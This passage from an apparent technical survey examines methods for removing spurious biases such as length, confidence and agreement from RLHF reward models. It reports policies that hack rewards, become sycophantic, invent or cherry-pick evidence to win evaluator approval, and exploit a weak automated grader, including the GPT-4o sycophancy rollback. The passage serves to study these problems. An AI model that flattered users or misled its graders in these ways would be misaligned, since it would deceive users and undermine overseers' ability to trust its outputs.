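1.0 = 2c + 0.2k and 0.32 = 0.1c + 0.1k,

so c = 0.2 and k = 3. But a model forced to attempt hard questions will make more mistakes, which opens a third channel and calls for a third instrument. Language offers many such channels. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of a writing tool that makes text more formal and in the process changes its punctuation, emotional intensity and conversational style. Writing the answer first and randomising the tone afterwards at least keeps refusals out, which is a good reason to prefer rewritten answers to instructed ones.

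### Add pairs that nobody judged

Asking people is slow, so most recent remedies add artificial pairs with labels assigned by rule. An early and simple one is RRM, short for robust reward model. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, divide the causes of a preference into how well an answer fits its prompt and "artifacts", such as length or bold type, that don't depend on the prompt. They then mix in answers written for other prompts and label the new pairs as follows:

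- An answer written for this prompt beats an answer written for another.
- Two answers written for other prompts tie.

With one original pair and four borrowed answers, each prompt yields 14 new pairs. The ties are meant to remove the artifacts. If a long essay about volcanoes and a short one about tax are paired under a request for a cake recipe, the pair is a tie because neither answers the request, and training penalizes a model that scores the long one higher.

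Liu, Xiong and colleagues claim that after this training artifacts no longer cause the preference label. That holds for the added pairs, whose labels follow a rule, but the training set still includes the original human labels and whatever taste they reflect. In the worked example, a linear model trained on equal numbers of original pairs and ties would give confidence a coefficient of 0.35, which is half of 0.7 and unrelated to the 0.2 that evaluators actually feel. A neural network can avoid even this reduction by learning to check whether an answer is on topic, scoring all off-topic answers alike, and still rewarding confidence at 0.7 in on-topic answers. The training also doesn't remove the reward for agreeing with the user, because agreement depends on the prompt and so isn't an artifact in this sense.

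In 2024, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. A policy trained using the new reward model won 52.49% of length-controlled comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, instead of 33.46%. These scores don't show which artifacts the reward model stopped rewarding.

Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, keeps the off-topic ties and adds pairs that teach the model what to value. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the attributes that ought to matter for a question, such as factuality. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, and the better version counts as preferred. Srivastava and colleagues keep mainly the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. For ties they use the loss

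−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points.

The two kinds of pair match the two faults quite well. Pairs that differ only in factuality train the model to detect accuracy, as far as its base model has learned the facts, which should make it rely less on confidence as a proxy. The ties reduce the effect of style on the reward, whatever the source of that effect, including evaluators' taste. Experiments support using both, since every version of Crome with ties was more robust than a version without them.

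These are the results on RewardBench for Bradley-Terry models built on Gemma-2-9B. The "hard chat" comparisons often pair a good answer with a worse one that looks attractive.

| Reward model | Average | Hard chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety, and it trails RRM on hard chat, where one would most hope for an improvement. On a more relevant benchmark, made of rewordings that preserve meaning, a pairwise version of Crome beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of change, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions.

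Srivastava and colleagues also prove that training on such pairs recovers the true weights, with an error that grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. But they acknowledge that making an answer clearer also changes its length, and they use the ties partly to deal with that.

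In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) started with 50,000 pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer. They had GPT-4o-mini write about 474,000 variants with the same content at a different length and 471,000 with different content at the same length. They then scored the pairs with an existing reward model instead of using the human labels. When the model scored a long answer A above a short answer B, they compared B with variants of A cut to B's length. If B scored higher in more than half of these comparisons, they concluded that length had decided the original preference. This happened in 47% of the pairs. They then trained new reward models to score B above the shortened A, and to score an answer above a version of the same length with worse content.

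The method works only if the shortened answer keeps its content. If shortening an answer about tax removes an exception along with the padding, B may win on merit, and the method will wrongly attribute the win to length. A classifier checked the rewrites but discarded few of them. The new label also comes from a reward model, so any bias that model has, other than length bias, carries over into the label.

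Their main test used pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had chosen a much shorter answer. The original reward model agreed with them 24.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, and the retrained one agreed 49.3% of the time. On RewardBench, accuracy also moved toward chance, falling from 71.8% to 49.1% on ordinary chat and rising from 33.4% to 52.9% on safety, where the right answer is often a short refusal. The original model seems to have relied mostly on length, and the training seems to have removed that reliance without putting much in its place. Oddly, the policy trained on the corrected model did far better in length-controlled comparisons, winning 37.2% instead of 19.0%. Removing a harmful incentive may help a good deal by itself, but Kim and colleagues do not explain how a reward model so close to chance produced this improvement.

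### Who decides what counts as a cause

Every constructed pair depends on a judgment about what should matter, and methods differ mainly in who or what makes it. In ReCouPLe, the evaluator does. In RRM, the designers decided that fit to the prompt counts as quality, and Kim and colleagues decided in advance that length does not. Crome leaves the judgment to a language model, which is easy to miss because the method needs no list of spurious attributes. It treats any attribute the language model doesn't list as a cause as spurious by default.

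Language models learned what counts as quality partly from human preferences, so their lists may well contain the biases that the method is meant to remove. If the list for a medical question includes "authoritative tone", Crome will generate thousands of pairs that reward it. When Srivastava and colleagues repeated the training with lists and rewrites from a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, Crome still beat RRM on RewardBench, by 85.2% to 82.5%. The method therefore does not need one particular language model, but this test does not rule out biases that both language models share.

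The developer should make this choice openly, since customer service and fact-checking need different lists of attributes. It takes little effort to have several people and several language models draw up lists for a few hundred prompts and to check where the lists differ. The developer should test each attribute that appears on only some of the lists before generating pairs from it.

### Build the separation into the model

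ODIN, published by Chen and colleagues in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs and trains their sum to predict which response the annotator chose. As Liu, Xiong and colleagues describe it, training pushes one output to correlate with response length and the other, the quality score, to be unrelated to length. The policy then trains on the quality score alone.

This is right only if quality and length are themselves uncorrelated. Take the worked example again, with confidence in the place of length and a model that reads accuracy perfectly. The evaluators' ratings follow 1.0A + 0.2C. The only split that leaves the quality score uncorrelated with C is

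1.0A + 0.2C = (A − 0.5C) + 0.7C.

The quality score now penalises confidence. Rewriting an answer to sound two units more confident, without changing its content, lowers its score by one point, when the score should stay the same. The correction removed the effect of the evaluators' taste for confidence, but it also removed the half a point per unit of confidence that came from its legitimate correlation with accuracy. This kind of overcorrection could help explain why Fein and colleagues found that a newer reward model marks down verbose but correct solutions.

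*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) has the same difficulty in a more general form. In its diagram, an arrow representing evaluators' taste runs directly from a spurious factor, such as length, to the human label. The method then requires the reward to be statistically independent of that factor. This is acceptable if the developer knows that length and the label are related only through taste. If longer answers are also better, requiring independence removes some of the information about quality from the reward.

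Both methods need to know the spurious factor beforehand. Yang and colleagues try to do without that knowledge. Their reward model, published in January 2026, is also called CausalRM but has nothing to do with the method of that name for user logs. It squeezes the language model's representation of an answer into two sets of numbers, 128 meant to be causal and 512 meant to be non-causal, and training combines four pressures:

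- The reward depends on the causal set alone and has to predict people's choices.
- A penalty limits how much information each set can carry.
- The two sets together must allow the original representation to be reconstructed.
- An adversary tries to predict the choices from the non-causal set, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail.

The adversary resembles the one that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used to hide evaluators' goals, but its effect here is puzzling. It pushes everything that predicts choices out of the non-causal set and into the causal set, the only alternative. In the worked example, confidence predicts choices through taste and borrowed credit, so the training should class it as causal. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors are recoverable, but their theorem relies on several environments in which the spurious factors vary while the causes of reward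 stay fixed. Their training procedure uses one dataset and no information about environments.

CausalRM nonetheless performs better than this argument would suggest. Yang and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in HH-RLHF. On test pairs where the phrase carried no information, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost 1.7. In mathematics, CausalRM's average score varied less with answer length than ODIN's, with a standard deviation across length groups of 0.03 compared with 0.12. Replacing a correct final answer with a wrong one lowered CausalRM's score 86% of the time, compared with 65% for the ordinary model.

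Much of the improvement seems to come from the limit on information. Removing it lowered accuracy in the planted-phrase test from 70.6% to 46.0%, while removing only the adversary lowered it to 67.3%. Perhaps a fixed phrase is easy to discard when the model can keep only limited information. Yang and colleagues call this a test of sycophancy, but a stock opening is much easier to filter out than agreement with a user's false belief, which runs through the whole answer. A flat relation between score and length is also ambiguous, because a good score could vary with length for legitimate reasons.

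In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) treat a text as the product of hidden variables, some spurious and some not. They prove two theorems about when any method could recover the non-spurious ones.

The first theorem applies when a developer can measure a stand-in for the bias, such as length or the presence of a stock phrase. If changes in the stand-in affect the distribution of the spurious variables strongly enough, the developer can recover the variables that are independent of it from the texts, up to a relabelling that loses no information. Two values of the stand-in can be enough. But the theorem defines the good variables as those independent of the stand-in, so if confidence is the stand-in and accuracy correlates with it, accuracy counts as spurious. The recovered variables may therefore leave out what the developer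 wanted, even though the theorem is correct.

The second theorem requires several evaluators who care about different things, but no stand-in. If one evaluator responds to variables 1 to 4 and another to variables 3 to 5, they share variables 3 and 4. The shared variables can be recovered if the evaluators' rewards follow a linear model and their weights vary enough. These variables capture the intended quality if every evaluator cares about all of it and they have no unwanted taste in common. If all evaluators liked confident wording, for example, that preference would count as quality. The theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on variables that can be computed from the text, so it doesn't help when the missing cause is a fact about the world.

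Ng and colleagues tested the first case on text. They added "Yes, you are right." so that it usually accompanied correct answers in training, then varied how often it accompanied them in the tests. The lowest test accuracy was 63% for their method, 54% for the method from *Beyond Reward Hacking* and 47% for an ordinary reward model. The models were small, built on BERT and GPT-2, and the bias was again a fixed phrase. They did not test the second theorem on text.

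### Matching the remedy to the fault

A rewriting experiment that tests both people and the reward model shows which problem to fix. If the score moves by 1.4 and people's ratings by 0.4, as in the worked example, most of the problem is borrowed credit. Randomised wording, or pairs that teach the model to recognise errors, would address it, while new instructions for evaluators would waste money. The remaining 0.4 is taste, and a model trained on better data about what evaluators prefer will still reproduce it. Only a rule that overrides evaluators' choices can remove it, such as a tie label or an explicit subtraction, and whoever adopts that rule has to justify it.

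| Remedy | Assumption behind the causal claim | Fault addressed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of prompts | People judge others' questions like their own | Credit borrowed from evaluators' traits | Simulation by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar |
| Random assignment of an attribute | Rewriting changes nothing else | Borrowed credit | Studies of text effects, not of reward training |
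| Balanced comparisons | The checks cover the causes that matter | Borrowed credit | UltraFeedback experiment with artificial labels |
| Written reasons (ReCouPLe) | The stated reason is the real one | Borrowed credit | Simulated robots, synthetic reasons |
| Instrumental variables | Relevance and exclusion | Borrowed credit | None for reward models |
| Off-topic pairs (RRM) | Style counts equally on and off topic | Both, in part | Better benchmark scores |
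| Causal pairs and ties (Crome) | The list of causes is right and the rewrites are clean | Both | Better scores, more robust to rewording, weaker on hard chat |
| Length counterfactuals | Shortening preserves content | Both, for length only | Length preference gone, accuracy near chance |
| Separate length output (ODIN) | Quality is unrelated to length | Taste, with a risk of overcorrection | Less sensitive to length in others' reruns |
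| Factored CausalRM | Limited capacity keeps spurious features out | Unclear | Resists a planted phrase, little affected by length |
| Recovery with a stand-in | No intended quality correlates with the stand-in | Taste, with a risk of losing quality | Proof, and planted biases in small models |
| Recovery from varied evaluators | Evaluators share no unwanted taste | Tastes that differ between evaluators | Proof only |

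## Test again after the policy has been optimised

Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from scoring reward models on a fixed set of prompts and answers, called the audit distribution. A policy trained against the corrected reward produces different answers, called the policy distribution, and a correction that worked on the audit distribution can fail on them.

### Training as an intervention

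In the worked example, the reward model added 0.7 points per unit of confidence, of which 0.5 came from accuracy. The effect of training on accuracy depends on how the policy becomes more confident. It might give the confident answers it already gives more often. If those are also its more accurate ones, with the same correlation of 0.5, accuracy rises by half a unit for each unit of confidence. Or it might learn to put "The answer is" in front of everything, which leaves accuracy unchanged. The reward model adds 0.7 points per unit of confidence in both cases.

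The first route can also fail. The two answers in a comparison often come from different language models, and the stronger model may be both more confident and more accurate. But when one policy gives several answers to the same question, the more confident ones aren't necessarily better.

The correlation between reward and length shifts in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2024), who measured it in direct preference optimisation. The policy's implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on the trained policy's answers. A length penalty made the answers shorter, but in 11 of 12 penalised settings, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in implicit reward on the policy's own answers.

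### What a correction can do to a policy

Lamparth and colleagues measure how much a reward relies on each feature with a linear regression over the audit answers:

r = g₁f₁ + g₂f₂ + … + remainder.

The f's are features such as length and confidence, and the coefficients g measure how strongly the reward depends linearly on each one. Unless the score is exactly linear in the listed features, the coefficients depend on the answers used in the audit as well as on the reward model.

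A single-feature mitigation is any change to the reward that brings one of these coefficients closer to zero. The simplest version subtracts the feature's estimated contribution:

corrected r = r − gᵢfᵢ.

On the audit answers, the coefficient for feature i is now exactly zero and the others haven't changed. This follows from the algebra, so a developer who checks the correction on the answers used to fit it will always find that it worked.

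The real test is to compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward, using the same starting model and the same β for both. There are five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | True quality | Other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Success with redirection | Rises | At least one changes |
| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
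| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

Bias substitution, which gives the paper its title, occurs when the policy can no longer earn reward through the penalised feature and training pushes it towards another one. The definition is somewhat loose because it counts a change in either direction, so a policy that became less confident after a length correction would also qualify. It is also somewhat narrow because it ignores partly legitimate features, and a shift towards one of those can also do harm.

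Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much or because the feature carried useful information. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying several corrections that each subtract only a fraction of the estimated contribution. If one of them improves true quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature may have been useful in itself, or it may only have accompanied something useful in the starting model's answers.

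Whether a correction helps can depend on which audit answers the developer used to fit it. In one simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, the reward contained the square of the targeted feature. The estimated coefficient was +1.0 on one audit set and −1.4 on another that differed only in the feature's average. The first correction lowered true reward by 0.10 and the second raised it by 0.14.

### Why the audit distribution is not enough

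Lamparth and colleagues prove that no statistic computed on the audit distribution can reliably separate the first four outcomes. This section works through their construction, with some correlations changed so that confidence rises.

Suppose the learned reward is length + confidence + accuracy, but only accuracy is true quality. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit answers. The correction removes length from the reward, and the developer trains with β = 1. If the features are normally distributed with variance 1 in the starting model's answers, removing length lowers the average of each other feature by its correlation with length in those answers, so a negative correlation raises the average. In the four starting models below, confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

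| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with redirection |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Length falls by one unit in every row. The reward model, the correction and the audit answers are the same in every row, so every audit statistic is too, even if the developer knows the true quality of each audit answer. A larger audit set or a longer list of features would not distinguish the rows, because they differ only in the starting model.

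If the audit answers come from the starting model itself, the developer can partly solve this problem by weighting each answer by exp(r / β), which imitates the optimised policy. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, as tends to happen under strong optimisation.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, it would cut the ratio of confident to plain answers from 148 to 12. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so a policy may behave differently after a correction simply because the reward has become weaker.

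The proof shows that audit scores can mislead, but not how often. Lamparth and colleagues discuss an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models trained on labels of varying quality. The models' accuracy on RewardBench predicted how well the optimised policies did. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Correlations of this size make accuracy scores useful for choosing which reward models to try first, but are too weak to settle whether a particular correction worked.

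Measuring the two policies' answers shows which outcome occurred, almost by definition, because the outcomes are defined by changes in average quality and average features under those policies. This is hard in practice because the developer needs a trustworthy measure of true quality and a list of the features that matter.

### The length-penalty experiment

To see whether substitution happens in a real language model, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that gives higher scores to triple spaces and invented quotations. They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt (four in this case) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from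 the score and ran each penalty with four random seeds.

Afterwards they tested the policies' knowledge with TriviaQA and MMLU. TriviaQA has open-ended questions, and the policy had to state how likely its answer was to be correct. MMLU is multiple choice.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
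| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on open-ended questions. Neither change happened without the penalty, so ordinary training against this reward model did not cause them. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both changes and called the penalty a success.

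Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one (the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing) fell from 0.72 to 0.65. The researchers found no significant change in how often the policy abandoned a correct answer after the user objected, which is one form of sycophancy.

With the strongest penalty, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 19 points wider than with no penalty, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. Results also varied a lot across the four seeds. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 29% to 52% with the strongest penalty, compared with 53% to 58% without one. At the middle penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to be statistically clear.

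The evidence that the penalty caused the damage is strong, because the three groups of runs were designed to differ only in the penalty. The explanation is less certain. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but" add tokens, and this reward model scores them lower anyway, so a length penalty creates a second incentive to drop them. But Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether confidence earned more reward in the trained policies' answers, or whether the policies declined to answer more often. Stating confidence as a number between 0 and 1 is also different from writing confident prose. The penalty may have harmed recall in some other way, without the policy lowering its stated confidence to match.

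The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one dataset, and a single language model graded all the TriviaQA answers. Other penalties may push a policy toward different behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who also trained policies with a length penalty and found that the remaining reward hacking took the form of over-cautious refusals, almost the opposite of overconfidence.

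### Re-testing published length corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections on five reward models. The first, a calibration method by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length over all the answers and subtracts it from the scores. The second, by Fein and colleagues, finds the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes it. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers, and the test selected the one the reward model scored highest.

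On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers pooled together. But a reward model picking the best of 64 answers compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

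Suppose, for example, that answers to recipe requests run to about 300 words and score around 5, while answers about capital cities run to about 20 words and score around 3. Among answers to the same prompt, length makes no difference to the score. When the answers are pooled, however, length and score correlate strongly, and a correction fitted to the pool subtracts about 0.7 points per 100 words. The corrected scores then rank a 250-word recipe above an equally good 350-word one. The original gap between recipes and capitals was meaningless, because comparisons don't determine the level of the scores for each prompt.

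The table gives the within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval and how often the corrected reward model's choice beat the original's, after adjustment for length. A win rate of 50% means no change in quality.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | Win rate | After removing the direction | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
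| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

The within-prompt correlation is the better diagnostic, but it doesn't predict quality either. The lowest win rate in the table, 46.2%, came from a correction that brought the correlation almost to zero. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the largest correlation after calibration, but its choices improved slightly.

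Most of these differences in quality are small. The clearest loss was on GSM8K, where calibration lowered the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%. The re-test didn't measure confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers, so it cannot separate substitution from overcorrection. The comparison also isn't quite neutral, because Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both the second correction and the re-test. The re-test used one fixed calibration strength, although Huang and colleagues let users adjust the strength and had reported win-rate gains of about 7 to 9.5 points after training policies with calibration.

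### Thirty works without a certificate

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting learned rewards and found that none reported enough to certify success. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, including the two in the re-test. Another 12 reported better policies but didn't measure enough of the other spurious features. The remaining 13 didn't isolate or measure the correction's effect on policy quality.

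RRM, Crome, ODIN and the length counterfactuals of Kim and colleagues are all among the twelve. Crome came closer than most, because it tracked length and refusals in the answers chosen with the corrected reward. Refusals of harmless requests were 0.1 to 0.7 points more common than with the ordinary reward model, a small increase that readers can judge only because it was measured.

"Not certified" does not mean "failed", and the standard is very demanding. Nobody can list every spurious feature, so a study can show at most that none of the features it measured became dominant. Still, none of the 30 works measured how confident the optimised policy's answers were, although it was well known that reward models give confident answers higher scores.

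### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Substitution concerns a reward that someone has edited. Shapira and colleagues study what optimisation does to an unedited reward that favours agreement with false beliefs. For a prompt in which the user states such a belief, they prove that the optimal policy changes the rate of agreement by

cov(agreement, exp(r / β)) / average of exp(r / β),

with both terms computed over the starting model's answers. Agreement therefore rises exactly when the agreeing answers have the higher average of exp(r / β).

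Suppose a starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing adds half a point of reward. The optimal policy agrees 40% of the time with β = 0.5 and 97% of the time with β = 0.1. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears if the starting model almost never agrees, but this holds only for mild optimisation. A model that starts at 1% reaches 2.7% with β = 0.5 and 60% with β = 0.1.

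Average rewards can also mispredict the effect of optimisation, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores. Suppose corrections all score 0.5, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Corrections then average 0.5 and agreeing answers 0.15. Starting from 20% agreement, the optimal policy agrees 19.5% of the time with β = 10, 23% with β = 1 and 66% with β = 0.5. A trial run with weak optimisation (β = 10) would have suggested that training reduces sycophancy.

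To find out how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues generated 128 answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested something false or challenged the model's answer. They instructed the model to endorse the user's position in half of the answers and to correct it in the other half. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The researchers had measured the rewards on answers from a different model, so the reward differences predicted the effect of selection on answers that had not been used to calculate them.

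The same reward model can therefore increase sycophancy on one question and reduce it on another. The overall effect depends on the mix of questions, and a single average over all prompts would hide these differences.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

β × log(average of exp(r / β) among agreeing answers / the same average among corrections),

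or zero if this is negative. In the example with the charming answers, it is 0.17 points with β = 1 and 1.03 with β = 0.5, so a penalty tuned in a gentle trial would be far too small for stronger training. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one stays closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced.

They did not test the penalty, which requires a detector of agreement. A policy trained against that detector may learn to endorse beliefs in ways it misses, for instance by choosing which facts to mention. The penalty also targets only one feature, so it could cause substitution.

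### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

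The company had tested the new policy before the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of real users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. No evaluation used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gave the evaluations and user trial more weight than the testers' concerns and completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had decided to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

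Testing on the policy distribution is not enough. The trial used answers from the optimised policy, but it judged them by users' approval, which was also part of the reward. If users' ratings favour agreement, a model trained on those ratings will do well in a trial based on them. The trial needed a separate measure of agreement, or a standard of quality other than approval.

The approval was also short-term. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A rating given seconds after reading an answer can't reflect whether the advice turned out well.

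Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on people's judgements of answers to their own prompts makes models more sycophantic, because people who hold a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. The case is consistent with this conjecture but is only weak evidence for it, because several things changed at once, OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and it did not publish results with the ratings removed.

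OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block its release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

### A checklist for corrected rewards

Lamparth and colleagues turn their results into recommendations for anyone who claims to have removed a bias. Combined with the lessons from sycophancy, they come to roughly this:

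- Before training, list the features that could take over from the penalised one. Length, confidence and sycophancy are the minimum, and an automated search for biases can suggest more.
- Choose a measure of quality that does not share the reward's tastes, such as fact-checked accuracy. Use more than one, since MMLU missed what TriviaQA caught.
- Train policies with and without the correction, from the same starting model and with several seeds. If that costs too much, use best-of-N selection, which needs no training.
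- Optimise as strongly as in the real training run. A weak trial can get even the direction of the effect wrong.
- Measure every listed feature in both policies' answers, and look at differences within prompts as well as overall averages.
- Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction. If it changed, rescale the scores or adjust β, so that a weaker reward doesn't pass for a removed bias.
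- If quality fell, try subtracting a half or a quarter as much.
- Repeat the test with a starting model from another family, and fit the correction again on audit answers from another source.
- Claim only that no substitution appeared among the features measured.

The comparison with an uncorrected policy matters most. Without it, the length-penalty experiment could not have shown that the penalty, rather than training in general, lowered accuracy.

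### When optimised answers become the next comparisons

Developers often repeat the whole cycle, starting with new comparisons of the trained policy's answers, as Stiennon and colleagues did. This can correct earlier mistakes. If the policy has learned to sound confident about everything, confidence becomes a poor sign of accuracy in its answers. A reward model trained on the new comparisons will put less weight on confidence, as in the worked example, where the coefficient fell from 0.7 to 0.3 for the second language model's answers.

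This works only if evaluators notice the errors, and optimisation makes errors harder to spot. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025), in which training on human feedback led models to defend wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. Evaluators under time pressure approved more answers, although correctness barely changed. Automated graders have the same weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), also cited there, trained a policy against a weak language model that checked answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Comparisons collected at that stage would train the next reward model to give high scores to whatever had misled the grader.

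The new answers may also vary too little. If nearly all of them are confident, few pairs differ in confidence, so its effect is hard to estimate. Halving the spread of a feature quadruples the number of comparisons needed to estimate its coefficient as precisely. It helps to keep some earlier comparisons and to have the policy write some answers in a deliberately different style.

The effects of corrections also carry over into the next round. If a length penalty has made a policy overconfident, evaluators in the next round will compare short, confident answers with one another. The developer may then discover and penalise the overconfidence, causing the policy to substitute another bias. Lamparth and colleagues warn that each round can move a bias, which becomes the next round's target.

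When feedback comes from ordinary use, the evaluators may change along with the answers, because people who dislike the new policy can leave. If the learned reward shifts between rounds, a developer then can't tell whether the answers or the evaluators caused it. A developer can check this by keeping a few hundred pairs of answers from the first round and having each new group of evaluators judge them again. If their choices match the original ones, a change in taste is unlikely to explain the shift.
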